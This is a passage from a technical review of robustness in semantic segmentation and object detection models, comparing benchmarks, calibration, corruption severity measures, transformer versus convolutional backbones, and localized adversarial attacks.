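HRNet, a network that keeps high-resolution features throughout, ranks last of the four on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes, but first by five points when trained on ACDC. The Cityscapes-trained model scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, so its design handles street scenes well. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it overfits to Cityscapes. An HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so learning to handle bad weather did not lower its score on clear images.

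The ranking also depends on the condition. DeepLabv2 is the worst of the four in fog and the best at night, a difference that an average over synthetic corruptions can't show.

### COCO-O and effective robustness

DetecBench uses only synthetic corruptions, so it has no equivalent of the ACDC test. The closest evidence for detectors comes from *COCO-O*, a set of 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled objects from the 80 COCO classes. A team led by Alibaba collected the images by searching the internet for combinations such as "cartoon + dog". The images fall into six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

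The team wanted to separate robustness from general quality, so it fitted a line to the results of 11 classic detectors and found that they kept about 45% of their COCO score. Effective robustness is the distance above or below that line:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}=\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}\times(r-0.45),$$

where $r$ is the share of the COCO score that the detector keeps. The second form shows that effective robustness doesn't fully remove the influence of clean performance. Two detectors that both keep 60% of their score get 6 points if they start at 40 mAP and 9 points if they start at 60.

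These are some of the team's results for detectors without extra training data:

| Detector | Backbone | COCO | COCO-O | Weather only | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | −0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 | +1.37 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | 34.2 | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN | PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | +4.33 |
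| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 27.8 | +0.02 |
| Double Heads | ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 30.4 | +0.62 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 | −1.49 |

PVTv2-B2, another transformer backbone, raised effective robustness by 4.7 points when it replaced ResNet-50, while the best of four alternative heads raised it by 1.0. Changing the neck, the layers between backbone and head that combine features of different scales, raised it by at most 0.3, and one design lowered it. RetinaNet showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the backbone matters more than the head or neck, at least among heads of similar design.

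The evidence that DETR's design reduces robustness is weaker. It comes from two models with ResNet-50 backbones, which do poorly mostly on art images. On the weather images, DETR kept 71% of its COCO score, while Faster R-CNN with the same backbone kept 67%. Training length may also matter, since DETR needs far longer training than Faster R-CNN, although longer training didn't make other detectors more robust in the team's own tests.

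DETR's relatives also did well in the team's comparison of 53 leading detectors. Among those with a Swin-L backbone and extra training data, the DETR relatives DINO and DETA scored 42.1 and 48.5 on COCO-O, while two detectors of other types, CBNetV2 and DyHead, scored 39.0 and 35.3. These detectors may have used different extra data, but if DETR's design has a disadvantage, a strong backbone and more data can make up for it.

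Detectors with large-scale pre-training scored highest. EVA kept 90% of its COCO score (64.2 fell to 57.8), whereas ViTDet-H, which had the highest effective robustness among detectors without extra data, kept 58%. The team warns that large pre-training sets may already contain sketches and cartoons, in which case COCO-O would not be new to these detectors.

### Do COCO-C and COCO-O agree?

Seven detectors appear both in COCO-O and in the COCO-C tests by Michaelis and colleagues, so a small version of the missing comparison is possible. The two studies didn't use identical weights, and their clean scores for the same detector differ by up to 1.8 points.

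| Detector | Backbone | Clean, from COCO-O | COCO-C | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32 groups | 41.2 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64 groups | 43.1 | 23.4 | 20.2 |

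Scores on the synthetic COCO-C predict COCO-O scores slightly better than clean scores do, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.93. For example, Cascade R-CNN beats Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 on clean images but loses to it on both COCO-C and COCO-O. But these results cover only seven closely related convolutional detectors, too few to tell whether the pattern would hold for transformers or for detectors with large-scale pre-training.

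Training on stylised images raised Faster R-CNN's score by 2.2 points on COCO-C and by 4.0 on COCO-O. The gain may be larger on COCO-O partly because the stylised images take their textures from paintings, and COCO-O contains paintings and other art.

RobustDet, the adversarial defence that Li and colleagues later broke, lowered an SSD detector's COCO-O score from 18.7 to 13.7. The COCO-O team takes this as a sign that detectors with such defences generalise poorly. But RobustDet also lowered the clean score from 42.0 to 31.0, so the COCO-O score was about the same share of the clean score with the defence (44%) as without it (45%).

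### Robust models are not always better calibrated

In real conditions, a model's confidence matters as well as its accuracy, because a car can slow down if it knows that it can't see well. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts pixels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

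$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ pixels fall into bin $b$. If a model is 90% confident about every pixel in a foggy image but only 60% of its labels are right, the error is 0.30.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* took models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC and on IDD, a set of street scenes from India. It compared ResNet models with SegFormer, ConvNeXt and two models based on plain vision transformers, SETR and Segmenter. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the mIoU error (100 minus mIoU) roughly tripled for the ResNet models but only doubled for the newer ones. The calibration error rose about fortyfold for all of them. SETR and Segmenter were hardly better than the ResNets on Cityscapes but among the best on ACDC, so clean scores alone would not have shown their advantage.

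A common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's class scores by one constant chosen on held-out images. A constant chosen on Cityscapes barely improved calibration on ACDC. Local temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts a separate constant for each pixel, improved it much more, even though that network was trained only on Cityscapes images.

The newer models were worse than a small ResNet-18 at recognising when images were unfamiliar. The team measured this by checking whether a model's average confidence was lower on IDD and ACDC images than on Cityscapes images. They see a trade-off between robustness and this ability, but it results partly from the measure. If a model still labels a snowy street correctly, its continued confidence is justified but worsens its result on this test.

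BRAVO avoids this problem by testing whether models give low confidence to objects from classes they have never seen, such as an animal on the road. It combines accuracy and calibration on known classes into a semantic score and computes a separate score for unknown objects. Across all submissions, the two scores had a correlation of −0.05. The table shows some of the results, with ECE in percent. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that comes in sizes S, B, L and g and was pre-trained on a very large set of unlabelled images. A linear head is a single layer that turns features directly into class scores.

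| Backbone and head | mIoU | ECE | Semantic score | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g, linear | 77.6 | 1.8 | 70.0 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2-g, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 5.0 | 49.7 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2-L, linear | 75.9 | 1.7 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| DINOv2-S, linear | 66.5 | 2.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

A version of DINOv2-L with smaller image patches won the challenge. It did well on both scores, so a model doesn't have to trade one for the other. On the same backbone, the Mask2Former head was slightly more accurate than the linear head and better at detecting unknown objects, but its confidence predicted its mistakes on known classes much less reliably. The finding that heads matter little for robustness therefore doesn't extend to confidence.

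SegFormer-B5 and DINOv2-S label pixels about equally well, but their calibration errors are 30.7 and 2.5. That gap may partly reflect how each entry computed its confidence. An ensemble from McGill University had a calibration error of 52.7, yet it was among the best at giving wrong pixels lower confidence than correct ones. This suggests that its confidence values were merely on the wrong scale.

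Vu and colleagues were surprised that a second track, which allowed training on several street datasets, produced no better results, but the winning team didn't enter that track. One of the two teams that entered both tracks raised its semantic score from 46.1 to 52.3 with the same design, but its model became worse at detecting unknown objects. More varied data may therefore improve accuracy and calibration even if the combined score barely changes.

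### What a severity level means

The Mannheim group compared real weather with synthetic corruptions at severity 3 only. Becker and colleagues showed in their May 2026 taxonomy that this level does a different amount of damage for each corruption. They sort degradations by where they arise (the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing, or data transfer) and by their visible effect, such as blur or noise.

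The table gives some of their comparisons of degraded COCO images with the originals. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the images, and higher values mean a larger difference. PSNR compares pixel values, and lower values mean a larger difference.

| Corruption | LPIPS, level 1 | LPIPS, level 3 | LPIPS, level 5 | PSNR, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.513 | 0.664 | 15.8 |
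| Defocus blur | 0.276 | 0.428 | 0.534 | 22.2 |
| Fog | 0.206 | 0.311 | 0.404 | 12.3 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.286 | 0.416 | 26.7 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.227 | 0.340 | 24.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.424 | 0.207 | 0.404 | 18.7 |

Measured by LPIPS, Gaussian noise at its lowest severity is stronger than fog, JPEG compression or pixelation at level 3. Elastic transformation is weakest at level 3, the level used in both Mannheim benchmarks. It also moves objects without moving their labelled boxes, so some of the measured drop in detector performance comes from misplaced labels.

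Which corruption ranks as strongest depends on the measure. Fog is stronger than Gaussian noise when measured by PSNR but much weaker when measured by LPIPS. Becker and colleagues therefore present the measurements as describing the images, not as predicting how hard they are for a detector.

Levels from different software packages are even less comparable. Gaussian blur at level 1 in the standard corruption set is about as strong as at level 3 in a set designed for image-quality research, where level 1 leaves the image unchanged.

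The paper's SSIM values should be used with caution. In the table for the standard set, Gaussian blur with a PSNR of 24.3 and an LPIPS of 0.32 has an SSIM loss of 0.009. In the table for the image-quality set, nearly the same blur (PSNR 24.2, LPIPS 0.30) has an SSIM loss of 0.202. SSIM was probably computed with different settings for the two tables.

Becker and colleagues tested detectors by applying 59 degradations, at five levels each, to all 5,000 COCO validation images. Nineteen come from the standard set and its extensions, 24 come from the image-quality set, and 16 imitate camera failures such as a damaged sensor or a faulty cable. YOLOv10 lost more of its mAP on the standard corruptions than on the image-quality ones at the same level. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the standard set's purpose as a stress test. But in their measurements, five of the 24 image-quality degradations,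 including impulse noise and quantization, left the images essentially unchanged at every level, so those five couldn't have lowered the score.

The camera failures produced more abrupt drops in performance, which the usual corruptions don't represent well. A model can therefore do well on the standard corruptions and still fail when a camera develops a fault. Becker and colleagues repeated the tests with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to check whether the trends hold across designs, not to rank the detectors.

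Their method can't yet show which severity level matches real fog or snow, because it requires an undamaged copy of each image. ACDC's clear-weather images show the same scenes from only roughly the same position and with different traffic, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count those differences as damage too. Becker and colleagues suggest quality measures that don't require an original. Researchers could use one to choose synthetic severity levels that match the real images, then test whether the models' scores also match.

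## Transformer and convolutional backbones: effects of design and of training

SemSegBench and DetecBench both found that transformer backbones mostly do better than convolutional ones on corrupted images. But the transformers in these benchmarks are newer, and many had more pre-training data and stronger data augmentation, so their design may not be the reason. When researchers trained both types of image classifier similarly, the transformers' lead shrank by more than half, and adding parts of the transformer other than attention to convolutional networks eliminated the rest. The evidence for segmentation and detection is less well controlled, but it suggests that design matters somewhat and that training can matter more.

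### SegFormer and FAN on corrupted images

*SegFormer* (2021) introduced the SegFormer model, tested its largest version on 16 of Kamann and Rother's corruptions, and compared the results with the scores they had published for older networks. The model scored 57.8 mIoU under Gaussian noise and 40.7 under snow, while the best older models scored 17.0 and 19.3. Its gain under Gaussian noise is 240% over the best older model. The paper reports a gain of up to 588%, which is relative to ICNet, one of the weaker models.

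Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* and added their own design, the fully attentional network (FAN), which uses attention between feature channels as well as between patches. The "hybrid" versions in the table start with two convolutional stages. DeiT-S is a small, plain vision transformer. Cityscapes-C results are averaged over the 16 corruptions.

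| Model | Backbone parameters | Clean mIoU | Cityscapes-C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 25M | 76.6 | 36.8 | 48% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | – | 78.6 | 42.5 | 54% |
| Swin-T | 28M | 78.1 | 47.3 | 61% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 79.0 | 54.4 | 69% |
| SETR, DeiT-S | 22M | 76.0 | 55.3 | 73% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 3M | 76.2 | 48.8 | 64% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 24M | 81.0 | 59.6 | 74% |
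| SegFormer-B5 | 81M | 82.4 | 65.8 | 80% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 26M | 81.5 | 66.4 | 81% |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77M | 82.3 | 68.7 | 83% |

Size can't explain all of this, since the tiny SegFormer-B0 beats DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 on corrupted images despite scoring lower on clean ones. The transformers in the table aren't always more robust than the convolutional networks, either. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, beats Swin-T by seven points under corruption.

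The results on COCO-C, all with Mask R-CNN, are similar:

| Backbone | Clean mAP | COCO-C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.9 | 21.3 | 53% |
| ResNet-101 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 56% |
| DeiT-S | 40.0 | 26.9 | 67% |
| Swin-T | 46.0 | 29.3 | 64% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 49.1 | 35.5 | 72% |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same detection head and score almost the same on clean images, yet DeiT-S scores 5.6 points higher on corrupted images.

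FAN is still vulnerable to noise. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compared the objects that a Mask R-CNN with FAN-S-Hybrid detected before and after Gaussian noise of severity 3 was added to the images. With the noise, the model missed many objects that it had detected in the clean images, although it also detected a few that it had missed.

### Why attention might help

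Zhou and colleagues think that attention makes a network robust by grouping the patches that belong together. For patch $i$, the weighted mix that attention computes is

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1,$$

where $v_j$ stands for the features of patch $j$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ is large if the network finds the two patches similar. Suppose a patch of road gives equal weight to 16 patches of road, each with its own independent noise. Averaging cuts the noise to a quarter, and the result still describes road. A convolution can average neighbouring positions too, but its weights are fixed, so at the edge of the road it mixes road with pavement.

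Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by feeding random noise into a small vision transformer and tracking how much remained after each block. They also estimated how many groups the patches formed by counting the large eigenvalues of their similarity matrix. The remaining noise and the number of groups fell together over the middle blocks. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank where the network reduces its resolution but hardly at all elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, attention has the same form as one step of an algorithm that compresses an input while keeping the relevant information.

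This makes the explanation plausible, but two quantities falling together doesn't show that grouping removes the noise. Adding FAN's channel attention tests design more directly. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, by 3.6 points for a small vision transformer, 4.0 for Swin-T and 1.7 for ConvNeXt-T. These gains show the value of attention between channels, but the grouping argument is mostly about attention between patches.

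The grouping explanation could also account for Swin's weaker results. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a local window contains nothing useful, attention still has to select something there and may pick up noise.

Another possible advantage is a larger receptive field, the area of the image that influences one output, because it lets a model use clean parts of an image to interpret corrupted ones. *SegFormer* put the same light head on several backbones and measured 34.7 mIoU on ADE20K with ResNet-50 and 45.4 with the similarly sized MiT-B2. The paper attributes the difference to MiT's larger receptive field, but the backbones differ in many other ways, and the test used only clean images.

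The third idea is that transformers rely less on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* tested this on Cityscapes by comparing each model's mIoU on images with little texture and on images cut into pieces and shuffled to remove shape. SegFormer-B1 relied more on shape than DeepLabV3+. But a DeepLabV3+ trained on images with the texture smoothed away relied on shape even more, and it was barely more robust to corruption than the ordinary DeepLabV3+. Its shape score is somewhat inflated because the test used the same smoothing. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding for classifiers that preferring shape does not by itself make a network robust.

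### Pre-training data

The strongest models in the two Mannheim benchmarks differ from a ResNet-50 in more than design. These are the usual pre-training datasets for some of them:

| Model | Pre-training data |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MiT, Swin-T | ImageNet-1k: 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes |
| Swin-L | ImageNet-22k: 14 million images in about 22,000 classes |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-22k, depending on the version |
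| GLIP with Swin-L | ImageNet-22k for the backbone, then about 27 million images with boxes or captions |
| InternImage, largest version | About 427 million images |

In DetecBench's comparisons, ResNet-50 and Swin-L differ in pre-training data as well as in backbone type and size. Results for ConvNeXt-B are hard to interpret without knowing which pre-trained version was used. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the ImageNet-22k version had a mean corruption error of 43.1 on ImageNet-C, compared with 46.8 for the ImageNet-1k version (lower is better), although the ImageNet-22k version also used larger images.

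*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) measures the effect of extra pre-training data with the backbone held fixed, using Swin-B on ADE20K. Under corruption, the model lost 17.3% of its clean mIoU with ImageNet-1k pre-training and 13.0% with ImageNet-22k. With only ImageNet-1k, Swin-B was less robust than the smaller Swin-S, which lost 15.8%. A larger transformer may need more pre-training data before its size improves robustness.

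The effect was smaller for detection. Pre-training on ImageNet-22k raised the COCO-C score of a Cascade Mask R-CNN with FAN-L-Hybrid from 40.6 to 42.0, and the share of its clean score that it kept from 75.0% to 76.2%. Extra pre-training data can't explain SegFormer's lead, because its MiT backbone was pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k. Differences in augmentation and training length could still contribute.

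### Equal training for image classifiers

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k, and both reached about 77% accuracy on clean images. They then tried to improve ResNet-50 with parts of the transformer's training recipe, including RandAugment, which applies random image operations such as rotation, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images.

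| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup with its usual optimiser | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that training is not the key to the gap in corruption error between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. However, their figures suggest that training and design both matter. The best training recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the models, and the remaining 4.3 points are good evidence that design has an effect. A gap also remained when they trained each model to imitate the other's outputs, with corruption errors of 54.2 for ResNet-50 and 49.3 for DeiT-S.

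Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with more changes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 38.8% of ImageNet-C images correctly, and the DeiT training recipe raised this to 43.9%. Adding a simple mechanism that reweights feature channels raised it to 50.1%, and changing how the network reduces resolution raised it to 52.1%. A vision transformer of similar size reached 58.0%.

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget. ResNet-50 reached 26.4% accuracy and DeiT-S 35.5%. When they replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU that transformers use, its accuracy rose to 35.5%, matching DeiT-S.

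It turned out that the remaining advantage under corruption doesn't require attention either. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained several variants of ResNet for 300 epochs with the DeiT recipe. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 comparison. They made three changes to the networks:

- The first layer cuts the image into separate patches, as a vision transformer does.
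- The convolutions use larger filters, up to 13 × 13 instead of 3 × 3.
- Each block has fewer activation and normalisation layers.

The resulting network had a corruption error of 42.3, slightly lower than DeiT-S's 42.8. Using 16 × 16 pixel patches alone reduced one variant's corruption error from 47.7 to 42.5, but also reduced its clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.9%.

Only some of these findings are relevant to segmentation and detection, where models need fine detail. Three of the four variants were slightly less robust with patches of 4 × 4 pixels than with the ordinary first layer. Swin and ConvNeXt both use 4 × 4 patches, and MiT uses small overlapping ones, so large patches can't be the reason for their robustness. Larger filters are a more likely reason, because they generally improved robustness up to a point, and ConvNeXt has them too. This supports the idea that a wide receptive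 field is useful, whether it comes from attention or convolution.

### Matched backbones for segmentation and detection

The test by Yamada and Otani is the closest equivalent for segmentation and detection. They used ResNet-50 and Swin-T, both pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, with Mask R-CNN on COCO and UPerNet on ADE20K. They also included two ResNet-50s whose pre-training was meant to make them robust, one with ANT, which trains on deliberately harmful noise, and the other with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix combined. The table shows how much of its clean score each model lost under the 15 standard corruptions after they trained the whole network on the new task.

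| Backbone | Loss on COCO | Loss on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Swin-T | 18.1% | 15.3% or 20.1% |

The paper reports both figures for Swin-T on ADE20K, in different charts. If the second is right, Swin-T leads the best ResNet-50 by only 1.3 points. The losses on COCO are also about half those Zhou and colleagues measured for a Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50. Yamada and Otani may have used milder corruptions, since their formula doesn't average over severities.

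The order was different when Yamada and Otani froze the backbone and trained only the head. On COCO, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix then lost less performance than Swin-T under noise (16% against 18%), blur (29% against 38%) and digital corruptions (15% against 18%). Swin-T lost less only under weather corruptions. Yamada and Otani think that training the whole network removes the robustness gained from augmentation but not the robustness that comes from the design.

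That would be an important advantage of transformers, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Swin's standard pre-training recipe includes heavy augmentation, and Yamada and Otani don't say that the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same. They also didn't use the robust augmentation methods in the second stage of training, where these might have preserved the ResNets' robustness. Comparing a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T trained with the same recipe in both stages would be a much better test.

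The style-transfer study compared SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone, training each from scratch on Cityscapes three times. Its robustness score is the average mIoU under a set of contrast changes, noise and filters, divided by clean mIoU. SegFormer scored 32.5% and DeepLabV3+ scored 27.1%. SegFormer therefore has some advantage even without pre-training, but the models' heads also differ, so the backbone may not explain all of it.

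### The same network with different training

That study mainly aimed to measure how much training on stylised images helps. Like Michaelis and colleagues, the team took the styles from paintings, but it divided each image into irregular cells and gave each cell a different style.

| Training images | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer-B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Stylised, best number of cells | 53.9% | 57.8% |

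Training on stylised images added 27 points for DeepLabV3+ and 25 for SegFormer, about five times the difference between the two models. DeepLabV3+ with this training was far more robust than SegFormer without it. The choice of training images therefore mattered much more for robustness to corruption than the choice between these two designs.

The gain in robustness came with some loss of clean mIoU, especially for rare classes. Stylising only a quarter or half of the cells avoided most of this loss and still improved robustness considerably. The best number of cells depended on the design. DeepLabV3+ gained little when each image had a single style and did best with 16 cells, while SegFormer did best with one or four.

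The study also reports better resistance to attack, but only under FGSM, which is too weak to show whether stylised training gives any real protection.

Training can also make SegFormer more robust without changing its design. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) alters the network's features during training instead of the input images. This increased the share of its clean score that SegFormer kept on Cityscapes-C by about 8% for the small versions and 6.5% for SegFormer-B5, without lowering clean scores. SegFormer-B3 trained this way was about as robust as a FAN-B-Hybrid that had its own improved training.

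### Foundation models

If training data matters so much, models trained on very large datasets should be especially robust. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 17 kinds of image change at five severities. The models tested include the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box; ODISE, which builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Painter, which treats segmentation as producing an image. The table shows the share of its clean score that each model kept on COCO, for outlining individual objects, and on ADE20K, for semantic segmentation.

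| Model | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 68% | 65% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L | 81% | 87% |
| InternImage-XL (COCO) or InternImage-H (ADE20K) | 81% | 87% |
| SAM, boxes from Focal-DINO | 81% | – |
| SAM, boxes from Grounding DINO | 80% | – |
| ODISE | 79% | 89% |
| Painter | 82% | 83% |

The foundation models were no more robust than Mask2Former with Swin-L. Painter kept the largest share of its performance on COCO but had the lowest score. InternImage, which is convolutional, did as well as Swin-L, so the type of backbone made no visible difference among these large models with extensive pre-training. The ResNet-50 model did much worse, but it is also much smaller and was trained on less data.

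SAM's result in this test depends partly on a separate detector, which supplies the boxes and classes. If blur makes the detector miss a car, SAM won't outline it. A test with correct boxes would show how robust SAM's own outlines are.

Blur and compression degraded all models the most. On ADE20K, SAM with Grounding DINO kept only 73% of its score for outlining objects, compared with 92% for Mask2Former with Swin-L. Part of this gap may exist because Mask2Former was trained on ADE20K and SAM was not. Schiappa and colleagues also had trouble reproducing Grounding DINO's published results, which makes the comparison less certain. The study predates SAM 2 and SAM 3, whose robustness may differ.

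### Corrupting only part of the image

A wide receptive field could also be a weakness, because it lets a disturbance in one place affect the labels elsewhere. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, investigated this with 14 segmentation models on Cityscapes. They divided each image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels, corrupted about half of them at random, and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the corrupted squares. These are some of the results at severity 3, in percent:

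| Model | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 79.1 | 27.9 | 75.4 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 26.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNet | 76.7 | 36.3 | 64.4 | 32.1 | 63.9 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 20.8 | 68.2 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.6 | 63.6 |

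SegFormer was much better than the other models inside the noisy squares. Outside them, where the image had no noise, its accuracy barely changed, while DeepLabV3 with ResNet lost 13 points. Inside the snowy squares, though, both DeepLabV3 models matched or beat SegFormer.

For the attacks, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues perturbed a small square in the centre of the image and measured accuracy only outside it. The ranking of the models largely reversed. With a square of 100 × 100 pixels, the accuracy of one transformer fell from 73% to 25% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with ResNet lost much less accuracy. Moving the square to a corner helped SegFormer very little, since attention can spread the square's effect across the whole image.

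These scores can't be read like other attack scores, because the test runs several attacks in a row, each aimed at the pixels that are still correct, and counts a pixel as wrong if any attack succeeded. If one perturbation makes the model misclassify the road and another the sky, both count as lost, even if no single perturbation could do both. The measured accuracy can therefore be lower than any single attack could achieve. For SegFormer, one attack on a 200 × 200 square removed about 60% of the accuracy outside it, and five attacks together removed about 95%. SegFormer is vulnerable, but the 95% figure is more than an attacker could achieve with one image.

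The study tested only two transformers, both small SegFormers, which is too few to establish that this is a contrast between transformers and convolutional networks, as it describes it. The convolutional PSPNet also lost a lot of accuracy when the square was larger. PSPNet pools information from the whole image, so the important property may be how widely a model spreads information, whether by attention or otherwise.

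Bai and colleagues attacked image classifiers with patches of texture covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S reached 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 19.7%, but training explained the difference. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with RandAugment and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues used existing weights for all their models, so differences in training may have affected their ranking too.

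They also averaged the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional model, and attacked the combination directly. With suitable weights, the combination kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to the attack and made fewer errors under noise than that model alone. The effect was clearest with DeepLabV3, and accuracy on clean images didn't drop.
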